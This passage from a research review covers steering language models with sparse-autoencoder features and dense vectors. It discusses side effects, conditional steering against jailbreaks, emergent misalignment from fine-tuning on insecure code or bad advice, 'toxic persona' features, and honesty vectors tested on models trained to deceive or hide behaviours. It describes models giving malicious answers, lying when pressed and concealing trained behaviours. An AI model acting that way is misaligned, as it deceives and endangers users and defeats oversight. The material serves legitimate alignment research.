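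| Method | Fewer false statements: Gemma 2 2B / Llama-3.1-8B / Qwen2.5-7B | Less bias: Gemma 2 2B / Llama-3.1-8B / Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference, removed | −0.66 / 0.31 / 0.49 | 5.22 / 5.46 / 6.76 |
| Difference, reset to a reference level | −0.96 / 0.32 / 1.16 | 2.00 / 4.08 / 2.09 |
| Difference, added | 0.04 / 0.77 / 0.23 | −0.41 / 4.14 / −0.05 |
| Variation, added at one layer | −0.79 / 1.71 / 0.57 | 1.77 / 2.12 / 5.18 |
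| Variation, added at several layers | −0.31 / 0.19 / 0.89 | 7.05 / 1.40 / 8.70 |

No method was best throughout. Adding the variation direction at several layers had the best ratio for bias in Gemma and Qwen and the worst in Llama. A weak edit can also have a high ratio, and Siu and colleagues note that this method reduced bias only slightly. E can't be negative, so a negative ratio means that the target behavior itself got worse. By that reading, four of the five methods made Gemma less factual. Siu and colleagues instead describe a negative ratio as a case in which side effects outweighed the improvement.

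The side effects depended on the model as much as on the method:

- Weakening refusal badly damaged commonsense morality in Llama and made it more willing to agree with toxic statements about social groups. In Qwen, the same kind of edit hardly affected either.
- Steering against statements that contradict a supplied text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.
- When the target was unsupported factual claims, two methods had opposite side effects in Llama. One reduced contradictions of a supplied text and the other increased them.
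- Bias edits changed the rate of false statements unpredictably in Gemma and Qwen.

Scores for social behaviors, such as flattering users or trying to prolong a conversation, lost the most, up to 76%. Reasoning scores changed little, with an entanglement below 2%, so testing only general ability would have missed most of the damage.

### Editing only when the input calls for it

The main reply to these costs is conditional steering. A classifier examines each prompt, and the software applies the edit only if the classifier flags it:

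h′ = h + c(x)αv

Here c(x) is 1 if the classifier flags prompt x and 0 otherwise. The edit can only affect answers to flagged prompts, so the loss of capability depends on how often the classifier flags harmless prompts, and the benefit depends on how often it flags harmful ones.

An early study, *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024), added a vector for safer behavior to Llama 2 7B and measured the quality of its replies on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions scored out of 10. A moderate edit lowered the success rate of jailbreaks from 20.3% to 19.3% and quality from 6.53 to 6.05. Applying the edit only to prompts that Llama Guard 2 flagged restored quality to 6.53, but the success rate was 20.0%, so most of the small reduction in jailbreaks was lost.

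They also trained the model to tolerate steering, adjusting its weights so that the steered model's predictions on harmless text stay close to those of the original unsteered model. The same moderate edit then cut the success rate from 20.4% to 17.7%, with a quality score of 6.43. Adding Llama Guard 2 restored quality to 6.63 but raised the success rate to 19.2%, leaving less than half of the gain. The classifier had flagged 70% of the adversarial prompts, so it seems to have missed a disproportionate number of those on which steering would have helped, plausibly because a prompt that gets past the model may get past the classifier too.

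According to the abstract, the best method prevented 44% of jailbreaks. In the main results, however, combining this training with safety fine-tuning lowered the jailbreak success rate from 20.3% to 13.5%, a reduction of about a third. Safety fine-tuning alone lowered it to 14.3%.

Conditional steering looked much better than constant steering in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment on Phi-3 Mini. They clamped feature 22373 to 12 only on prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe. The model refused 85.9% of harmful Wild Guard prompts, down from 96.0% with constant steering, but its refusals of safe prompts fell from 68.4% to 9.1%. Its scores recovered to 66.2% on MMLU and 84.7% on GSM8K. The test favored the method, because the classifier came from the creators of Wild Guard and also judged whether the model had refused.

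A simpler alternative is for the software to return a fixed refusal once a classifier has flagged a prompt, which would stop at least as many harmful answers as steering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest reserving steering for borderline prompts, where the classifier is unsure and a fixed refusal would be too blunt, but they did not test this.

Siu and colleagues applied conditional steering to other behaviors. Compared with edits that had no safeguard against side effects, it usually kept the intended effect and reduced entanglement. It worked poorly for social bias, and they suggest this was because the bias questions looked too much like the ordinary prompts used to set the classifier's threshold, so the edit switched on too often. Conditional edits could still have serious side effects. When they used one to stop Llama from contradicting a supplied text, the model also became more willing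 to answer harmful requests, more biased and worse at moral judgments.

### From refusal to moral reasoning

The philosophy feature damaged capabilities as much as the refusal feature did, so there is little reason to expect a moral feature such as "fairness" to be harmless at the same strength. An experimenter should measure the loss of capability at the strength needed to change moral answers, using written answers and math as well as multiple-choice questions.

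Vectors for moral traits such as care or loyalty can probably weaken a model's safeguards too, since a vector for JSON can. The closest evidence is the corrigibility vector, which raised the average attack success rate in Llama by 18 points before Li and Kasneci corrected it. Nobody knows whether Yu and colleagues' edits to moral foundations made the models easier to misuse. Checking would require testing the edited models on harmful requests, both with and without jailbreaks.

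The success of single refusal features is weak evidence of what a moral feature can do. Developers train models to refuse in a few standard ways, and the first words of a refusal largely determine the rest. O'Brien and colleagues found useful features using just one refused request. Moral arguments have no standard opening, and the beginning of an answer determines much less of what follows. In Xu and Sun's experiment, matching the first-word prediction produced by a Kantian prompt had almost no effect on the rest of the answer.

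Conditional steering is also harder to apply to moral reasoning than to refusal. A classifier can screen for requests that a model should refuse, and people agree about many of those. But moral considerations can arise in almost any request, such as a question about dividing an inheritance or a draft of a layoff notice. A narrow classifier would miss these cases, and broadening it would trigger the edit so often that most of the capability loss would return. Selective steering for honesty, described in the next section, has a more clearly defined target.

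The jailbreak experiments did not directly test whether a changed moral judgment would survive a hostile user. The attacks were designed to obtain harmful content, and none involved arguing a steered model out of a moral view. A multi-turn attack could test this by giving another language model ten turns to reverse the steered model's verdict on a dilemma. The experimenter would then compare the attacker's success rate with its rate against an unsteered model that started with the same verdict.

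## Features behind broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Most of the moral edits described so far changed a rating or verdict modestly. The best evidence that a single SAE feature can change a model's whole character comes from research on models that became malicious as a side effect of training.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, "misalignment" meaning conduct against people's interests or intentions. Other bad training data has the same effect. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to get money, the original model suggested freelancing and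 selling valuables, while the retrained one suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the features behind this broad misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and personal finance. Correct answers did not make the model broadly misaligned, but wrong answers did in every subject, and subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones. They measured misalignment as the share of answers to 44 open-ended prompts that a grading model judged to show an intent to harm or control people, or to promote illegal or unethical acts.

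Their SAE had 2.1 million features and took its input from the middle layer. They averaged each feature's activation on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features whose average rose most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at a strength of 0.4 times the usual length of the activations, twice the limit in Yu and colleagues' main experiments. For the 40 features that caused the most misalignment, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. This procedure identified ten features.

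The strongest of the ten features was feature 10, named "toxic persona". It is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks with instructions to play an unscrupulous character. Several of the other nine concern sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

When Wang and colleagues turned up the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o, the model gave cartoonishly villainous answers. Offered a single wish, it asked for unlimited control over the lives of all people. Turning the feature down in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment by different amounts. OpenAI reports that this almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal information. Some answers steered towards misalignment were incoherent or broke off, and OpenAI says that adding one vector can feel like a "blunt instrument" compared with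 fine-tuning.

An experiment on prediction loss suggests why training on bad advice activates a villainous persona. Turning up the toxic persona feature in the original model made it better at predicting all the sets of wrong answers and worse at predicting almost all the sets of correct ones. Training strengthens whatever makes its examples more likely, so training on wrong answers should strengthen this feature and bring out the persona's other traits.

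The feature explains only part of the misalignment. Turning it up made the model recommend more crimes but not state more falsehoods, whereas turning up a sarcasm feature did produce falsehoods. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviors, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures.

### Features that fell, and features that cause

The first search considered only features that became more active after fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes a search among those that became less active. The feature whose activity fell most is active at the marker that opens each assistant reply and on explanatory writing in the style of ChatGPT. Turning it back up brought misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. The other features in this search that reduced misalignment all increased incoherence.

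Restoring many of these features realigns a misaligned model, but turning them down in a normal model causes little misalignment. They seem to protect against bad behavior, while the toxic persona feature causes it.

A large change in activation is also an unreliable sign that a feature matters. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimated each feature's influence on a given answer instead:

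δᵢ = −(g·dᵢ)((a − ā)·dᵢ)

Here a is the activation at a token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the direction that reduces the answer's likelihood fastest. The estimate is large when a feature is more active than usual and its activity makes the answer more likely. The researchers computed the estimate for 35 pairs of good and bad answers that a misaligned model had given to the same prompts, and ranked features by the difference in the estimate between the two answers in each pair.

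More of the top 100 features on this ranking changed misalignment when steered than of the top 100 ranked by change in activation. The top feature on this ranking responds to heated political argument and produces incendiary text. It raised misalignment by 53%, more than any other feature on either list. The same feature also came first in a separate search for what makes the model endorse users' beliefs when it shouldn't, and it raised that behavior by 40%. A researcher who studied only one of these faults would probably have given the feature too narrow a label.

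### The same search in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the search in chat versions of four open models, using a better-controlled comparison. They fine-tuned each model once on harmful answers and once on good answers in the same subject (medicine, law or computer security), then compared the two results, so changes that came from the subject should cancel out.

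They read the descriptions of the features that differed most and chose about 30 per model by hand. They asked each steered model eight open-ended questions 30 times, and GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence. Like Wang and colleagues, they reported the steering strength that gave the most misalignment while keeping at most 10% of answers incoherent.

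| Model | Features that caused misalignment | Strongest feature | Misaligned when steered | Incoherent when steered | Misaligned after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 9.6% | 25.4–35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 10.0% | 16.7–27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 33 | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 2.5% | 22.9–27.1% |
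| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 25 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 9.6% | 20.7–26.7% |

In both Gemma models, steering a single feature produced more misalignment than any of the fine-tuning runs. However, the steering figures overstate the effect, because each is the best result from many features and strengths, chosen on the same eight questions used to measure the effect. The 10% cap on incoherent answers is also weak evidence about capability, because the judge's instructions allowed a completely incorrect answer to score 100 for coherence.

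As a control, Vetter and colleagues drew 50 random features per model from the same pool of strongly shifted features and applied each at its best strength. On average, the random features made 0.06% of answers misaligned in Gemma 2, 0.06% in Llama and 0.20% in Qwen, compared with 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28% for the features chosen by hand. They give no such figures for Gemma 3, where the largest effect occurred.

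The results agree with OpenAI's on the main points. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthened features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusal and for the assistant's identity. Three of the four Llama features had already appeared in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), which used a different selection method. In all four models, how much a feature had shifted did not predict how well it steered the model, which supports Dupre la Tour and Mossing's objection to ranking features by the size of their shift.

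Suppression was less consistent. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers when Vetter and colleagues turned features down in the misaligned models.

| Model and feature turned down | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, no steering | 35.0 | 25.4 | 27.1 |
| Gemma 3, harmful jailbreak persona | 5.4 | 16.3 | 6.3 |
| Gemma 3, AI colonization | 4.2 | 8.8 | 7.1 |
| Gemma 2, no steering | 27.5 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
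| Gemma 2, prescriptive gender morality | 11.7 | 14.6 | 9.6 |
| Gemma 2, megalomaniac declarations | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Turning up the jailbreak persona feature made Gemma 3 misaligned far more often than turning up any other feature, but turning it down left nearly two thirds of the misalignment from legal training. Turning up the AI colonization feature caused misalignment in only 4.4% of answers, yet turning it down removed more misalignment than turning down the jailbreak persona did in two of the three training subjects. A feature that can cause misalignment is therefore not always the one responsible for it after fine-tuning.

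Strengthening features that fine-tuning had weakened also reduced misalignment. For example, strengthening a feature for claims about the assistant's role cut medical misalignment in Llama from 22.9% to 1.7%. Editing OpenAI's assistant feature made the model more coherent, but none of these edits generally did.

### Tracing the features to web text

If the features existed before fine-tuning, the models must have learned them from their original training data. That data is not public, so Vetter and colleagues ranked one million web documents from an open training collection by each feature's average activation. The top documents for the jailbreak persona described fictional villains. Others were about coercion and domination, including first-person accounts of abuse. The top documents for the sarcasm features shared a mocking tone but no particular subject. This ranking identifies the kind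 of text that activates a feature, but not which texts the model learned it from.

They then fine-tuned models on the raw top 1,000 such documents for each of 23 features, and the feature's activity rose in 21 cases. For three of the features, they also had a language model clean up the best documents and pair them with suitable questions. Training on these human-written texts made at most 4.6% of answers misaligned. In the run that reached 4.6%, 32% of answers were incoherent.

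Synthetic data produced more misalignment. GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, and after training on these, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and incoherent ones 9.6% of the time. When random documents inspired the synthetic data instead, 4.0% of answers were misaligned. The subject matter therefore contributes, but so does either the question-and-answer format or something about machine-written text, and the experiment can't distinguish between these two.

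Wang and colleagues also found that human-written data, even when faulty, hardly activated the toxic persona feature. This suggests that training on text about villains is not enough to make a chat model act like a villain. The training examples may need to show the assistant itself behaving badly.

### A vector from one piece of harmful code

Broad misalignment can also arise without fine-tuning on thousands of examples. The post *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* extends the earlier work on vectors optimized on a single example. The researchers built four vectors for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B that each made the model insert one harmful snippet into a web server, such as code that deletes every file or leaks the server's password file. They added each vector, along with a second vector that discourages refusals, while asking the model eight unrelated questions.

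When the model was steered with the password vector and asked what it would do as ruler of the world, 27 of its 100 answers contained the string "surveil" and 18 contained "suppress". Neither string appeared in answers from the unsteered model or from the model steered with only the anti-refusal vector. For some other questions, the anti-refusal vector accounts for much of the change. When asked about gender roles, the model used "nurturing" in 26 answers with that vector alone and in 33 with the password vector added. Counting words is a crude measure, but a grading model also rated the answers with harmful-code vectors as much less aligned.

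The four vectors had cosine similarities between 0.22 and 0.37, with a median of 0.27. If each vector were the sum of a part shared by all four and a part unrelated to the others, a similarity of 0.27 would mean that the shared part made up about 27% of the vector's squared length, or about half its length. The overlap is far above chance, but the examples do not all recover a single "misalignment direction".

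The effect also depended on steering strength, though the experimenters compared strengths only on the question about ruling the world. Moderate steering with one vector produced talk of suppressing dissent, while strong steering produced code and talk of hacking. They speculate that at moderate strength only the general part of the vector fits an unrelated question, and at high strength the vector overrides the question. In informal tests, less blatantly malicious code did not have the broad effect.

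Training and steering can both turn a narrow fault into the same broad misconduct, so the breadth is a property of certain directions inside the model. Such directions are uncommon, since OpenAI kept 10 of 1,000 candidates and about 20% of the features Vetter and colleagues picked by hand worked. A villain persona may also be unusually easy to induce, because fiction and online argument already contain that character, with a consistent way of speaking. No similar stock character exists for giving fairness slightly more weight in a decision, so the success of persona features doesn't imply that a "fairness" feature would have equally wide effects.

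### Steering only the dishonest tokens

A broad direction can also be used for repair. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) built a dense vector for honesty in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. In each of 50 training scenarios, the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. One version of the prompt instructed the model to report truthfully and the other to deflect. They trained a linear classifier on the activations to get a direction v of length 1 and a boundary m between honest and dishonest answers.

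Let p = v·h be a token's position along the direction. Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token. The two selective methods change only tokens with p below m:

- Target steering moves the token to a fixed position s on the honest side: h′ = h + (s − p)v
- Mirror steering moves it in proportion to its distance from the boundary: h′ = h + 2α(m − p)v

With α = 1, the mirror method moves a token from below the boundary to the same distance above it, so a token at −2 moves to +2. The main experiments used α = 4, which puts a token seven times as far above the boundary as it was below. For target steering, s lay 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer. Both methods therefore push dishonest tokens well past where honest answers normally lie.

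The table gives results for Llama. A language model scored honesty and coherence from 0 to 100 on 112 new scenarios. The last column shows how often the steered model's answers to ordinary requests beat the unsteered model's on AlpacaEval, where 50% means no loss in quality.

| Instruction and steering | Honesty | Coherence | Win rate on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be honest, no steering | 93 | 95 | not applicable |
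| Told to deflect, no steering | 24 | 94 | not applicable |
| Told to deflect, uniform | 75 | 89 | about 9% |
| Told to deflect, target | 77 | 87 | about 9% |
| Told to deflect, mirror | 62 | 89 | about 42% |

Mirror steering preserved far more capability than uniform steering but restored less honesty. MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models will lie when pressed to, allows a fairer comparison. Uniform steering raised Llama's honesty on MASK from 53.6% to 77.1% and mirror steering raised it to 75.5%, so mirror steering achieved almost the same effect with much less loss of capability. It also produced less repetition in long conversations.

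Target steering scored highest on MASK, at 81.2%, but in Llama it reduced capability as much as uniform steering did. Many tokens in ordinary requests lie near or below the honesty boundary. Target steering moves all of them a long way, while mirror steering hardly moves those close to the boundary. Target steering preserved capability in Qwen, and also with a second vector that made dismissive answers more compassionate.

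All of these results came from steering the tokens of both the prompt and the reply. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens that Llama wrote, honesty reached just 38 to 42. Much of the benefit seems to come from changing how the model processes the instruction to deflect, which fits Xu and Sun's finding that later tokens continue to depend on the prompt.

The vector also worked in situations unlike its training scenarios. In Among Us, a game in which two "impostors" must deceive their crewmates, steering the impostors raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. The 95% may partly reflect worse play by the impostors, because target steering also damaged ordinary answers. On AuditBench, whose models are trained to hide a behavior and deny it, an investigating agent uncovered the behavior about 80% to 90% of the time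 with this vector, compared with about 40% with an earlier honesty vector.

### Suppressing the character and keeping the habit

Emergent misalignment is easy to train away, at least by the usual score. Wang and colleagues trained their insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only one answer (0.1%) was scored as misaligned, and that one was ambiguous. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5%.

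The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Its toxic persona feature had become less active but had not returned to its original level. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly suppresses the broad misalignment, while training on the original subject does more to undo what the model learned. The toxic persona feature can also reveal a problem that the misalignment score misses, since it became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and the score was still zero.

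Herbster and colleagues found that steering for honesty only partly reversed emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice lowered Llama's honesty on MASK from 56.3% to 46.2%. A vector computed on the original model raised it above its original level, to 79.4% with target steering and 74.6% with mirror steering, so enough of the honesty direction had survived fine-tuning for the vector to work. But the share of misaligned answers to open-ended questions fell only from 40.7% to 24.2% with target steering and 20.8% with mirror steering, which left the model far more malicious than it was before fine-tuning.

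Restoring OpenAI's assistant feature removed nearly all of the measured misalignment, but a run-time edit works only while it is on. Blocking misalignment-related features during training is an attempt to avoid that problem. The 44 test prompts are about wishes, money and power rather than coding, so a developer who restored the assistant feature and saw a misalignment score below 1% would still have to check whether the model was writing insecure code.

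## Feature edits compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A developer who wants a model to give fairness more weight can ask for it in the prompt, fine-tune the model on examples, or edit its features. Prompting is simpler than editing features, and fine-tuning is well established. Several studies have compared these methods directly, but most test whether a method can make a model mention a topic or adopt a tone. The few that test values leave out SAE features.

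### AxBench

The best-known comparison is *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025). For each test, they sampled 500 concepts from the public labels of SAE features for two Gemma 2 chat models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o-mini to help build 144 short training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

The first task, detection, is to recognize passages that contain the concept. Some test passages use a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that respond only to the word. The score is the probability that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

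The second task is steering. The model answers ten everyday instructions per concept, and each method has to work the concept into the answers. A language model rates every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

S is 0 if any rating is 0, so a fluent, helpful answer that never mentions the concept scores 0. An answer with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. For methods with an adjustable strength, Wu and colleagues chose the strength using five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five.

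| Method | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that edits activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (trained direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.938 |
| Dense vector | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.695 |
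| SAE feature that detects the concept best | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.917 |

The steering figures are averages over two layers, and full fine-tuning covered only 20 concepts. Because the lowest score above zero is 1, an average of 0.17 means that at most 17% of the SAE-steered answers earned any points. The corresponding share for prompting in the larger model is at least 54%.

Like the SAE, ReFT-r1 steers by adding one direction to the residual stream, but it learns that direction by training on examples of the desired answers. It scored more than three times as high as the SAE, and at one layer of the smaller model it nearly matched LoRA (0.633 against 0.637). The SAE's weakness therefore doesn't come from steering by adding a vector.

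Choosing the SAE feature that best detected each concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 without improving steering. Arad and colleagues' distinction between input and output features would explain this. Detection was also fairly easy, since a method that only counted words scored 0.914.

Wu and colleagues accept that the labels are part of the problem. An automated pipeline generated them, and it tends to describe individual words and miss abstractions. If a feature's label is wrong, the benchmark tests whether the feature can produce a concept that it doesn't represent.

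### The reply from Jørgensen and Hansen

In 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen tested that explanation with labels from human tags on Stack Exchange. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, required each feature to pass a lenient version of Arad and colleagues' output test, and kept the 50 best matches per forum. They clamped each feature at 20 strengths and chose the best strength for each by cross-validation, using 20 instructions instead of ten. The tests covered 11 forums and two layers of the larger Gemma 2 model.

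For several forums, the average score was about the same as LoRA's in AxBench, which is more than three times the original SAE score. Prompts still did better, and their scores also rose with the new concepts. When Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at whether the concept appeared, features did almost as well as prompts. Most of the gap must therefore come from fluency and following the instruction, which fits their description of feature steering as "controlled damage".

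The result is weaker than it seems as evidence that feature edits approach fine-tuning, because Jørgensen and Hansen didn't train any LoRA add-ons. They compared their scores with the published LoRA figure, which comes from different concepts and layers. The new concepts were simpler, which raised the scores for prompting and might have raised LoRA's too. The comparison with dense vectors has the same problem, since prompting was the only alternative they tested on the new concepts.

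It is also unclear which change helped most. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept. The choice of features seems to matter more, since features from the new procedure steered better than random ones even when both kept their old automated labels.

A more basic limitation for moral editing is that the procedure keeps only the pairs of tags and features that match well, out of thousands of possible pairs. This shows that an SAE contains some features that steer reliably towards topics such as baseball. But a researcher who wants to change how a model weighs fairness can't drop that target if no feature matches it well.

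### What the edit does to accuracy

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a steered model can still reason, which AxBench doesn't measure. The study uses Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Given a request such as "be funny", Auto Steer generates examples with and without that behavior, finds SAE features that distinguish them, and calculates how far to turn each one up or down.

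The experimenters applied 14 such requests while Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters worked through 171 MMLU questions in writing. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 1 to 5 for the requested behavior and for coherence.

| Method | 8B: behavior | 8B: coherence | 8B: accuracy | 70B: behavior | 70B: coherence | 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 4.94 | 85.5% |
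| Prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 4.94 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Compared with prompting, Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 19.9 percentage points in the smaller model and 13.5 in the larger one. Accuracy fell most with requests that don't suit an exam. In the smaller model, it fell to 32.2% with the request to be funny and to 24.7% with the request to be educational and accessible. The experimenters counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't mark its final choice, so these figures reflect both bad reasoning and answers that broke down before the end.

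Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best balance, but their prompts changed behavior very little. Compared with no prompt, prompting raised the behavior score by 0.20 in the smaller model and 0.02 in the larger one, while Auto Steer raised it by 0.56 and 0.48. A method that barely changes behavior will usually have few side effects. The researchers acknowledge that they tested Auto Steer only at its default strength. A weaker edit might have raised the score as much as the prompts did, with much milder side effects than the default.

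None of the 14 requests concerned values. The closest were requests for empathy, which the judge scored partly on whether the answer sounded warm.

### Training on preferences

Developers often fine-tune models on preference data: pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Two studies used such data to compare SAE edits with fine-tuning.

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, kept the model frozen and trained a small adapter that decides, token by token, which SAE features to turn up or down at one layer. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the adapter fitted the preference data slightly better than full fine-tuning did, with a loss of 2.46 against 2.74. But the adapter reduced accuracy on GSM8K math problems from 75.7% to zero, while the fine-tuned model scored 77.8%. In the 2-billion-parameter version, both methods greatly reduced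 math accuracy, from 53.5% to 7.1% with the adapter and 4.4% with fine-tuning. The larger fine-tuned model was a public one from another team, so differences in training may partly explain why its math accuracy didn't fall.

The adapter works only through SAE features, so Ferrao and colleagues could check which ones it relied on. They grouped the features by label and switched off the adapter's control over one group at a time. In the smaller model, removing its control over formatting and style features raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while removing its control over ethics, safety and honesty features raised it only to 2.63. The adapter had learned to satisfy the preferences mainly by changing the formatting and style of answers.

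*DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) selects features separately for each prompt. It encodes the prompt with an SAE at an early or middle layer, then uses a precomputed table to find the features in a later SAE that are more common in bad answers to similar prompts. It weakens those features only on tokens where they are already active.

On MT-Bench, this method scored about as well as fine-tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train on preference data, in both Gemma 2 models (4.39 against 4.36, and 5.02 against 5.05). In Qwen3-8B, DPO scored clearly higher (5.52 against 4.86). Scores on knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed. Editing one fixed set of features for all prompts produced worse answers than not steering at all in both Gemma models.

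That last result matters here because most moral edits also use a fixed set of features. But Wedgwood and colleagues also found that the features they edited mostly concerned style and how answers were organized. A high score on general preferences is therefore poor evidence that a method can change a model's values.

### CounterMoral

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) compared methods directly on moral judgments. Each edit template has an action, a linking verb, the usual judgment and a new one. For example, an edit should make the model complete "cheating on an exam illustrates" with "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". GPT-4 generated more than 1,200 templates, divided among deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and care ethics, which bases morality on caring relationships.

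The five methods work very differently:

- Single-layer fine-tuning trains the weights of one layer on the new sentence.
- LoRA trains its add-on on the new sentence.
- ROME calculates a small change to one layer's weights that ties the action phrase to the new judgment.
- SERAC stores edits outside the model. A classifier decides whether a prompt concerns one of them and, if so, passes it to a second model.
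- IKE puts demonstrations of the edit in the prompt, so it is a form of prompting.

Reliability is how often the new judgment becomes the model's first choice on the original sentence. Two paraphrase scores measure the same thing on reworded sentences, one using ten rewordings of the action, such as "bending the rules during an exam", and the other using ten rewordings of the linking verb. The neighbor score measures how much probabilities change for ten similar actions that should keep their old judgment, so lower is better. The table gives averages over the 300 specific actions for each theory.

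| Method | Reliability | Reworded action | Reworded relation | Neighbor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.0005 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.0009 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.0004 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.0000 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.0027 |

LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, had the best paraphrase scores. Ripa and Davies write that editing methods generally outperform fine-tuning, but that is true only of the single-layer version, which failed to learn more than a third of the edits. Its paraphrase scores are therefore weak evidence about fine-tuning in general.

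ROME scores low on reworded actions because it attaches the new judgment to the last token of the action phrase, and a reworded action no longer contains that phrase.

The neighbor scores look excellent but are hard to interpret, because a large relative change in a small probability barely affects them. The first version of this test gave every method the same result, so Ripa and Davies replaced it with the absolute change in probability. If a model gives "creativity" a probability of 0.0001 after some neighboring action, and an edit makes it ten times as likely, the score is only 0.0009, the same as LoRA's average. Ripa and Davies acknowledge that their test of neighbors was limited.

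The benchmark was tested mainly on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with no training in following instructions. The research was an honors thesis completed in 2024, and the only newer model was Llama 2 7B, used in a small test of ROME. The edits are word swaps, and some have little to do with morality. One changes what funding wildlife conservation protects from "biodiversity" to "tourism", although it could protect both. A model that calls cheating creative might still advise a student not to cheat, but the benchmark doesn't test this. It also includes no SAE method, so its scores can't be used to compare feature edits with LoRA.

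### Fine-tuning and dense vectors on the same values

Two studies come closer to measuring a change in values. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tried to weaken one of Schwartz's ten values at a time in three models. They fine-tuned LoRA adapters on survey questions, setting every rating for the target value to 1 out of 6 and leaving all other ratings at the model's usual answer. As a control, they trained another adapter on the same questions with no ratings changed.

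They then tested the models on Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. For each post, GPT-4o had marked which verdict to expect from someone who cares more about the value and from someone who cares less. The score is

G = Σ w(y) · [p_after(y) − p_before(y)]

where y is the verdict. The weight w is 1 for the verdict expected from someone who cares less, −1 for the opposite one and 0.5 for the remaining one. Moving 10 points of probability from one of the expected verdicts to its opposite therefore changes G by 20 points.

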